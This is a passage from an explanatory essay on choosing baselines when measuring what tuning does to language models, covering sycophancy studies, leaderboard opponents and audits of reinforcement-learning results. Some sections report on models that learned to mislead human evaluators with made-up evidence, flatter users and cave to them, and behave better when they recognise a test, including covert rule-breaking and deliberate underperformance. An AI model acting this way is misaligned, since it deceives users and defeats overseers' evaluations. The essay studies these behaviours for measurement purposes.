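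The other mathematics results are mixed. On Math-500, the pretrained Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version under one automatic grader and 0.8 points higher under another. The tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.20% on Math-500 to 76.34% on a version with altered problems, which the paper interprets as a sign of brittle reasoning. But the problems were altered to make familiar solution methods fail, so the drop is evidence against tuning only if the pretrained model's score falls by less. Overall, the results are good evidence that large pretrained models can solve many of these problems without tuning, but much weaker evidence that tuning made the models worse.

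### Assistant text in pretraining data

"Untuned" had a fairly definite meaning for GPT-3. Now, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, pretraining data often include instruction-following datasets, whether or not developers add them deliberately. Many developers also end pretraining with mid-training, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. A model can therefore be trained on a great many questions with well-reasoned answers before tuning officially begins.

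In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the pretrained Olmo-3-7B to begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version that Olmo's developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model scored 75%. The measured gain from reinforcement learning is therefore 33 points if the baseline is the pretrained model alone, but −3 points if the baseline includes the fixed opening.

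The researchers chose this opening by taking 20 that the model was already likely to use, trying them on 30 training problems, and keeping the one for which repeated answers agreed most often, without using test scores. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. As in the token comparison by Lin and colleagues, the tuned and pretrained models differed most at the very start of their answers.

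In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the computer-generated reasoning examples began with "Okay". To test whether this was why opening a response with "Okay" improved accuracy, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mid-training set and trained the model again. Accuracy with the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, almost the same as the 38.3% with "Okay". Mid-training data can therefore make an arbitrary word trigger reasoning. But the underlying ability may not all come from mid-training, since "Okay" already improved accuracy before that stage.

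The opening of an answer also affects refusals. Olmo-3-7B tended to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones when its answer began with "I'm sorry", while starting with "Okay," led to more harmful answers. The opening that helped with mathematics made its refusals more selective and closer to those of the tuned versions. A refusal rate for a pretrained model is therefore incomplete without the prompt and opening used.

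Pretrained models also differ greatly in how often they refuse. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that untuned versions of Ministral, Llama and Qwen refused 29.5%, 47.5% and 97.5% of the same 200 harmful requests, and that tuning raised all three rates. Tuning could raise Qwen's rate by at most 2.5 points but Ministral's by up to 70.5, so comparing the two gains would reveal little about whose tuning was better. On a different test, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that even a tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

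Some researchers now deliberately include safety training in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks meant to draw out harmful text succeeded 2.92% of the time against one such model and 1.01% against a variant, compared with 9.89% for a model pretrained without the reflections. If a developer tuned the 1.01% model and used the untuned version as the baseline, tuning could appear to lower the attack success rate by at most about one percentage point.

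## Harms that appear only beside the starting model

Some effects of tuning are visible only when the tuned model is compared with its starting model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared what people believed about each model's answers with whether the answers were right. People accepted 48% of the tuned model's faulty programs as correct. Alone, that figure may only reflect how hard it is to spot bugs in ten minutes. It is evidence about training because the same group accepted just 30% of the starting model's faulty programs.

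### Wrong answers that look right

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for its problem, 34 on average.

The researchers made the two starting models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training Llama-2-7B on 531 example answers with arguments and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 example programs. They then tuned each with PPO. For the reading task, they made one version using a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments for this same task, and another using a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a couple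 of simple tests themselves.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew which model had produced an answer.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers approved by evaluators (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
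| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. Guessing between two possible answers gives an error rate of about 50%, so the evaluators in the first setting ended up doing worse than chance.

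A win rate would have recorded all this as progress. Suppose a judge prefers an answer they approve of to one they don't, and calls everything else a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the tuned model's win rate is

w = ½ + (a_tuned − a_start)/2

where a is the share of answers approved. The three rises in approval then give win rates of 53%, 55% and 57% over the starting model. Wen and colleagues ran no such contest, but a team that did, and looked at nothing else, would have reported a modest gain for models that were hardly more often right.

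Judging by the records, the evaluators do not seem to have put less effort into the tuned models' answers. The readers used their full three minutes for both models. The programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The last row of the table also makes it unlikely that a few gullible people caused the result, although the programming figure comes from only ten evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049.

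The evaluators' comments give some idea of what had changed. The tuned reading model produced more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The tuned programming model produced tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the dataset's. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness did rise, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less.

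Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and dispute what the comparison means. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left. The reward models never received the passage. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, the reward model couldn't recognise it, and there was little to reward except a plausible argument. In the programming task, the program also cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short.

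Chandna and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 49% to 72% under the general reward when they used full passages and a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation in any of the three.

This is a serious objection to treating the result as typical of RLHF. The starting model was the right baseline for measuring what this training run did, and the run did make evaluators worse at their job. But using the right baseline doesn't make a badly built run representative. We also don't know whether the repaired model's remaining 28% of wrong answers would be harder for people to catch, which is what Wen and colleagues set out to measure.

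OpenAI had a similar problem in a product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the update seemed slightly off, but users responded well in A/B tests, which compare reactions to two versions. OpenAI released the update, users complained that it flattered them, and within days the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

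### One sycophancy test, two developers

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this kind of flattery and agreement, which tells users what they want to hear. Many blame preference training, with some reason. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a public Anthropic dataset. They also tested five assistants, one of which, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. But all five had already been tuned, so we can't determine from these rates how much tuning contributed. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

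Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had included the missing baseline, the model before RLHF. In their test, an invented user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% means the user had no influence on average. Anthropic's largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. The rate was similar after any number of RLHF steps, including zero, so in this comparison RLHF had added almost nothing to it.

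A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compare the two results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The pretrained davinci matched the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, while two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly did agree with users. With OpenAI's pretrained models as the baseline, nearly all of the sycophancy would appear to come from tuning.

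Several simple explanations for the disagreement failed. Anthropic's prompts had ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which were missing from the first OpenAI runs. Adding them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Counting how often the agreeing answer was more likely, instead of averaging its probability, changed little. Scale doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the pretrained version of GPT-4 scored 56.7%. Readers wondered whether context distillation had trained an assistant prompt into Anthropic's "zero-step" model, but Perez said it had not.

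That leaves the pretraining data as the most likely cause, though nobody outside the two companies could check. Web text contains forums where people mostly agree and forums where they mostly argue, and a pretrained model has to predict which kind of conversation it is continuing. Whatever the cause, a gap of nearly 40 points between two developers' untuned models means that neither can substitute for the other, or for a third developer's untuned model.

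### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Some developers now release a copy of the model from every training stage, so outsiders can use the actual starting model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran the opinion test on three such families. Preference tuning in these families used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close relative, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Two of the families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, then went through RLVR.

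| Answers matching the user's view | Pretrained | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The pretrained scores lie between Anthropic's and OpenAI's, though a language model judged the written answers this time, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

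Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is not the main cause of sycophancy. The SmolLM3 row supports this well, since sycophancy rose during mid-training, before SFT. The other rows support it less clearly. Preference tuning added 7.2 points to Tülu 3, and the largest single jump for Olmo 3, 11.7 points, came from RLVR, the stage that rewards checkable answers. Reinforcement learning may therefore still be a cause even if preference tuning is not the main one. For Olmo 3, the increase is 21.9 points over the pretrained model, 13.9 over the SFT model, or 11.7 over the model from which RLVR began.

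Results disagree more sharply when the user objects to an answer the model has already given. In the same paper, the pretrained Llama 3.1 model from which Tülu 3 was built abandoned correct answers 59.0% of the time, and the final Tülu 3 did so 45.7% of the time, so tuning seems to have helped. Yao and colleagues tested the same two models and found that tuning made the problem worse. In their experiment, the model answered with a single letter and the user replied only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model they could compare abandoned its answers more often than its pretrained version, even on questions where the two had been equally confident.

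The kind of objection probably explains part of this. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, which even a pretrained model may treat as evidence. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained Llama 3.1 switched about half the time once the user named a different answer.

Pretrained models also change their answers when the user gives them no reason to. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a short moral story and a prewritten answer attributed to the assistant, followed by a user reply that in some runs was an irrelevant remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B still reversed the prewritten answer 46% of the time after such a remark. A pretrained model's raw reversal rate therefore reflects both sycophancy and instability, so tuning that only made the model steadier would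 appear to reduce sycophancy.

Huang and Cai subtract the rate for irrelevant remarks. Across 29 model lineages, this corrected measure typically changed by 11 percentage points from the pretrained to the final model, rising in some and falling in others. In Olmo 3, the big increase came during mid-training, soon after the developers introduced data containing instructions, and took the measure from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps. As with the alignment tax, averages can hide which questions are affected. Two models tuned differently from the same pretrained model tended to give way on different questions.

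There is a second way in which steadiness can pass for independence. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds its answer a against a rival x by its lead,

lead = ln p(a) − ln p(x)

and define the push of a user's claim as the amount by which it shrinks that lead. With only two options, the model switches when the push exceeds the lead. Take an invented pretrained model with a lead of 1 and a tuned one with a lead of 4, and let the user's claim push both by 2. The pretrained model switches and the tuned one doesn't, yet the claim carried the same weight with each. In the real models, tuning multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. This is why tuned models switched less often when the user's claim came with the question, without being any less influenced by it. The larger lead protects wrong answers from correction just as well as right ones from bad advice.

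The measured effect of one training stage on one model can vary a lot with the test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues challenged Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. It gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues, who used harder rebuttals, measured 60.5% and 63.8% for the same two stages, so the increase from SFT to DPO was 20 points on one test and about 3 on the other.

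Blank and colleagues also traced the source of their 20 points. For half of the DPO data, the better answers came from Qwen3-32B, which gives in easily, and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which seldom does. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Almost none of the data showed a user correcting the assistant, and the researchers found no example of the assistant giving in wrongly. DPO with the same starting model and prompts moved the rate up or down depending on which answers counted as better, so it makes little sense to ask whether DPO causes sycophancy in general.

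### When the tuned model recognises the test

A before-and-after comparison assumes that both models take the test in the same way, which is doubtful if they can work out that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, faced this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The baselines were the same models after OpenAI's usual tuning but before this extra training.

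The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment. If a model behaves better when it thinks so, and training makes it think so more often, the measured rate falls even if its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Write q for the share of tests that the model recognises, c_T for its rate of covert actions when it does, and c_N for the rate when it doesn't:

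rate = q·c_T + (1 − q)·c_N

If c_T is 2% and c_N is 20% (invented values), raising q from 30% to 80% lowers the measured rate from 14.6% to 5.6%, even though c_T and c_N stay the same.

The researchers tested whether recognition mattered by intervening on it. Being aware of the test reduced covert actions, and being unaware of it increased them. The researchers therefore say they can't rule out that recognition accounts for part of the fall.

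Test recognition would have to be extremely common to account for the whole fall in covert action from 13% to 0.4%. Even if o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognised, and c_N, the rate of covert action in unrecognised tests, stayed the same, the share of unrecognised tests would have to shrink about 32-fold. The trained model would therefore have to recognise at least 97% of tests. A training method that only halved the rate would be much harder to defend, because recognising half the tests could be enough. Comparing only runs whose reasoning never mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and training may change which runs are left to compare.

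## Leaderboards that measure every model against one opponent

Outsiders often can't test a model both before and after its training, so many rely on public leaderboards. Some leaderboards compare every model with the same opponent, so a new model needs only one set of comparisons, however many models are already listed. But the scores depend heavily on the opponent. In January 2024, AlpacaEval switched to a stronger opponent and a new judge, and GPT-4's score fell from 95.3% to 23.6%.

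### AlpacaEval changes its opponent

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of 805 instructions. In 2023, it compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, using GPT-4 as the judge and presenting the two answers in random order. On a sample of about 650 instructions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human and 62.2% for a rule that always picked the longer answer.

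On 3 January 2024, the developers made GPT-4 Turbo both the opponent and the judge because they wanted a harder test that better reflected the state of the art. The newer scores below come from Dubois and colleagues.

| Model | Against text-davinci-003, judged by GPT-4 | Against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |
| Difference | 68.8 points | 21.0 points |

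The change of opponent can't explain all the differences in this table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing only the opponent shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, so the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B should have stayed the same, but it shrank from 4.03 to 2.45. One possible reason is that the new judge gives a probability instead of picking a winner, which moves very high and very low win rates closer to 50%.

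Still, the change of opponent probably accounts for most of GPT-4's 71.7-point drop. When Dubois and colleagues tried three different judges but kept GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, no model's score moved by more than 17.3 points.

A stronger opponent can make the benefit of tuning look small. On the old leaderboard, a model tuned with PPO on human preferences scored 41.2%, 14.7 points above Alpaca-7B, which had only supervised training. If the log-odds gap between the two models stayed the same against GPT-4 Turbo, the PPO model would score about 4.9%, only 2.3 points above Alpaca-7B.

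AlpacaEval's developers acknowledge that their checks against human judges don't establish whether a win rate against one reference model is a good measure. They also note on the *Leaderboard* page that the test doesn't cover safety, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is harmless.

### Arena-Hard and its opponents

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built a harder test called Arena-Hard. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo score them for qualities such as complexity and specificity, and kept 500. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt before rating the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. Evaluating a model costs about $20.

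Arena-Hard's opponent was GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues call it a strong baseline, but it was weaker than AlpacaEval's new opponent, against which it scored 22.1%. The weaker opponent left more room at the top of the scale for newer models. On Arena-Hard, 87.4% of model pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap, compared with 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The two benchmarks also used different prompts, so the choice of opponent may not explain this difference.

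Li and colleagues convert the results to Bradley–Terry strengths, but this can't correct for a badly chosen opponent. If every comparison involves the same opponent, a model's fitted strength is the log-odds of its win rate, so ranking models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

The later version, Arena-Hard-v2.0, has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it to test 22 models, using each in turn as the opponent for all the others. They also ranked the models from comparisons between all 231 pairs. The table converts their correlations into the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order with each opponent, when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

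| Opponent | Position among the 22 models | Pairs ordered differently from the full comparison | Pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Top | 21 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 5 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near the bottom | 20 | 64 |

The middling opponent did best of the three on both measures. This pattern is only a rough guide, because the ranking that agreed best with Chatbot Arena used Qwen3 32B as the opponent, and it still had about 48 pairs in a different order. That is far more than the 21 pairs that differed from the full comparison when o3 was the opponent, so most of the disagreement with people must come from something other than the choice of opponent, such as the judge or the choice of prompts.

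### When win rates bunch together

Very weak or very strong opponents make poor baselines because of saturation, where win rates crowd together near 100% or 0%. Suppose an SFT model has a Bradley–Terry strength of 0, the RL-tuned version has 0.5, and a later version has 1. An evaluator could choose a very weak opponent (strength −4), a middling one (0.5) or a very strong one (5).

| Model | Against the weak opponent | Against the middling opponent | Against the strong opponent |
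|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 98.2% | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| RL-tuned model | 98.9% | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| Later version | 99.3% | 62.2% | 1.8% |

On 500 prompts, the later version would win about 122 more comparisons than the SFT model against the middling opponent, but only about 6 more against either of the others. Converting the percentages to log-odds would recover the true distances if the win rates were exact, but they are estimates, and with a gap of only 6 or so wins, a few chance results could reverse the order of the two models.

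The formula for sampling error shows how much harder the job becomes. A small increase d in strength raises a win rate w by about w(1 − w)d, while the standard error of w on n prompts is √[w(1 − w)/n]. Both shrink as w approaches 0 or 1, but the gain shrinks faster. The number of prompts needed to detect the same increase is therefore proportional to

1/[w(1 − w)]

This is 4 when w is 50% and about 21 when w is 95%, so an evaluator would need roughly five times as many prompts at 95%.

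AlpacaEval's change of opponent gave the strongest models room to score higher but compressed the weakest models' win rates near zero. In March 2024, the last five models on the length-controlled leaderboard had raw win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%.

On Arena-Hard-v2.0, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the opponent, those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the opponent. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any opponent.

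If one of two models does better on 55% of the informative prompts, detecting the difference reliably takes 617 informative prompts, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the opponent and 1,370 with o3, but the test has only 750. If one model does better on 60% of the informative prompts, 251 prompts in total are enough with o3 Mini and 341 with o3. The test would therefore often miss a small gain from tuning, even with a well-chosen opponent.

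### Judgments that go round in a circle

If a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single strength score per model can describe those preferences. Such preferences are called non-transitive, and they can arise even if the judge is consistent on every prompt.

The choice of opponent can determine which model comes first on a leaderboard. Suppose a test has equal numbers of coding, history and poetry prompts, and the judge ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on history, and C, A, B on poetry. A then beats B on two thirds of the prompts (coding and poetry), B beats C on two thirds (coding and history), and C beats A on two thirds (history and poetry). C therefore comes first if the opponent is A, A comes first if it is B, and B comes first if it is C.

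Xu and colleagues looked for non-transitive preferences among 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three clearly unequal models and 8.5% for three closely matched ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much worse judge, with rates of 21–23%. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, caused part of the problem. Judging each pair in both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17–44% for GPT-4 Turbo.

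Asking the judge to reason before choosing made its preferences depend less on the order of the answers, but roughly doubled the number of non-transitive cases among the closely matched models. Arena-Hard also has its judge reason first, so its rankings may have the same weakness, though Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

Xu and colleagues found no complete circles of wins when they averaged over all instructions and judged each pair four times. They found one when they judged each pair only once, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

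Smaller inconsistencies remained even with four judgments. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two models should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

These inconsistencies changed the rankings. When each of the 20 models was used in turn as the opponent, only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models held the same position in any given pair of rankings. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both count as having moved. Sampling error would cause some swaps even if the judge's preferences were perfectly transitive.

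To avoid relying on one opponent, Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. They then fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results. For 20 models, this requires 190 pairings instead of 19. With 805 instructions per pairing and four judgments per instruction, judge calls rise from about 61,000 to 612,000.

After length correction, AlpacaEval ordered 17 of the 190 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, and the round-robin ordered 13 differently, a modest improvement for ten times the work. If preferences are non-transitive, the strengths fitted from a round-robin still depend on which models take part.

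Xu and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer pairings. The evaluator compares a new model with a random opponent and estimates its strength from the result. The evaluator then repeatedly pairs it with the remaining opponent closest to it in estimated strength, updating the estimate each time. Adding a twentieth model takes five pairings instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

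### The model's own predecessor or someone else's product

A leaderboard needs a common opponent because it ranks many models. A team measuring the effect of its own training has only two models to compare and can test them directly against each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a common opponent when there are three models or fewer, or when a natural baseline exists.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) applied a modified version of PPO to SFT models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They compared the resulting models with both the SFT models and ChatGPT, and reported alignment comparable to ChatGPT's.

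Only the comparison with the SFT models isolates the effect of tuning, since ChatGPT also differs in size, pretraining and demonstrations. Written in Bradley–Terry strengths, the comparison with ChatGPT has two parts:

s(tuned) − s(ChatGPT) = [s(tuned) − s(SFT)] + [s(SFT) − s(ChatGPT)]

The first bracket is the gain from reinforcement learning, and the second is how far the SFT model was from ChatGPT before that training began. If the tuned model wins exactly half its comparisons with ChatGPT, the brackets cancel out, but we can't tell how large either one is. Two projects could therefore both truthfully report that they had matched ChatGPT after very different gains. If one project's SFT model already won 45% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, it would need only a small improvement to draw level, and the tuned version should beat it 55% of the time. If the other's SFT model won only 20%, the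 tuned version should beat it 80% of the time.

Comparing a tuned model with ChatGPT is more useful to someone choosing a model than comparing it with its starting model, since a model can improve greatly on a poor starting model and still be poor. But the result can go out of date because OpenAI can change ChatGPT between evaluations, as it did in April 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT more flattering to users.

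### A control group of other companies' models

Outsiders sometimes suspect that a company has trained its model to avoid certain topics, but they can't obtain the version from before that training. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose using several other companies' models as a control group. The control models can have biases of their own, as long as they are not known to share the suspected policy.

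They choose these models by three principles. The models should come from different providers or development pipelines, which makes them less likely to share a policy. Their architectures and training should vary, so that membership of one model family can't easily explain a difference. They should also answer the same prompts under the same conditions as the model under investigation.

In one of their two methods, a judge scores each answer on a scale from factual objectivity to open censorship or company framing. For question i, the deviation of the target model T is

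d_i = s_i(T) − median of s_i over the other models

The overall result is the median of d_i across all questions. Suppose that on one question, seven other models score 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and the target scores 6. The median of the seven is 2, so d_i is 4. Dropping the model that also scored 6 would leave the median at 2, so a single model with the same policy as the target has little effect on the result.

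This matters because the eight models Arbabi and Kerschbaum used don't all satisfy the first principle. The set includes DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek's own website and the same model hosted by Amazon, as well as Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's chatbot based on Llama 4. The researchers excluded the judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the control group because a judge may favour its own answers.

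A control group of this kind can show that one company's model is unusual, but not how much tuning changed that model. If every company had trained its models to avoid the same topic, the target's deviation would be zero. A large deviation could come from pretraining data, tuning or a filter on the website. If the website version of DeepSeek-R1 avoids a question that the Amazon-hosted version answers, the cause is more likely to be something DeepSeek added to its website than the model's training.

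## Mathematics results with starting models scored too low

Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so evaluators can measure gains without a judge or an opponent. But an untuned model's score still depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit and the program that reads its answers. In 2025, several widely shared papers reported large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning with little or no useful feedback. An audit then found that most of these papers had reported scores for their starting models that were well below other published measurements.

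In RLVR, which rewards checkable answers, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program usually looks for the final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame, so a right answer written elsewhere may count as wrong. GRPO, the method in most of these experiments, converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the average reward for all answers to the same problem and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

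### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested how much reward quality matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's pretrained mathematics model, with different rewards and testing it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. One run rewarded answers that matched the correct solution. Other runs rewarded answers that matched the starting model's most common answer out of 64, answers with anything inside \boxed{}, answers that matched a particular wrong solution, or answers picked by a coin toss.

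The starting model scored 49.4%. Training it with correct rewards added 29.1 points, rewarding wrong solutions added 24.1, and assigning rewards by coin toss added 21.4. Coin-toss rewards are a useful trivial baseline for RLVR, as the three-sentence rule was for summaries. A new reward that raises this model's score by 20 points has not outperformed them.

The effect mostly disappeared with other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually stayed level or got worse with random rewards, and OLMo 2 improved significantly only with correct solutions. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen models could therefore easily attribute a gain to the reward when it came from the starting model.

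The figures changed as the researchers revised the work. The first release gave gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards and 15.8 for random ones, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by a co-author in the newsletter Interconnects. Another version gave 28.8 and 21.4.

### An audit of seven papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in *Spurious Rewards* and six other papers with those in Qwen's own releases and in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). *A Sober Look* had re-evaluated models under standard settings.

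The other six papers were *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers*, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The table gives the suspected problems as summarised by Baobao Algorithm Notes in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*. The suspicions are partly guesswork, because the auditors had only the settings each paper disclosed.

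| Paper | What training rewarded | Suspected problem with the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious Rewards | Correct, wrong or random answers | Far below other measurements |
| Maximizing Confidence | The model's confidence | An answer format the model didn't follow |
| One Training Example | Right answers to one problem | Low temperature, and different procedures before and after training |
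| Without External Rewards | The model's own certainty | No worked examples, and a poor answer format |
| Without Verifiers | High probability for the reference answer | A temperature of 0, against Qwen's advice |
| Entropy Minimization | Low uncertainty | Very low temperature |
| Self-Train | Agreement among the model's own answers | Temperature or prompt may have differed |

Evaluation problems can hide ability that the starting model already has. A short length limit, for example, can cut off an answer before its last line. During training, the model practises under the test's conditions, so its score can rise even if its mathematical ability doesn't improve.

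Chandak and colleagues found that in quite a few cases the tuned model scored lower than its starting model had scored elsewhere. Some of Qwen's official scores used worked examples in the prompt, while the tuned models' prompts had none. They concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat what prompting alone achieves.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% when measured independently, about 15 points above its starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. The last column below shows the gains if the independent measurements replace the starting scores and the tuned scores stay the same.

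| Reward | Tuned score | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong solutions | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Anything in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher start, random rewards achieve less than half of the gain from correct ones, instead of nearly three quarters. The 6.5-point gain that remains for random rewards is only slightly more than the 5.6 points by which the random-reward figure changed between releases. But the 7.7-point advantage of correct over random rewards is the same in both columns, because both runs began from the same model. Researchers can compare two rewards without an accurate starting score, but they need one to claim that either reward improved the model substantially.

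### Whether a better setup would raise both scores

The last column mixes two evaluation setups, since the tuned scores come from one and the higher starting score from another. A reader of the audit objected that a better setup might add 15 points to every model, before and after training. If it adds a points to the starting score and b points to the tuned score, the gain from random rewards becomes

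gain = 21.4 − a + b

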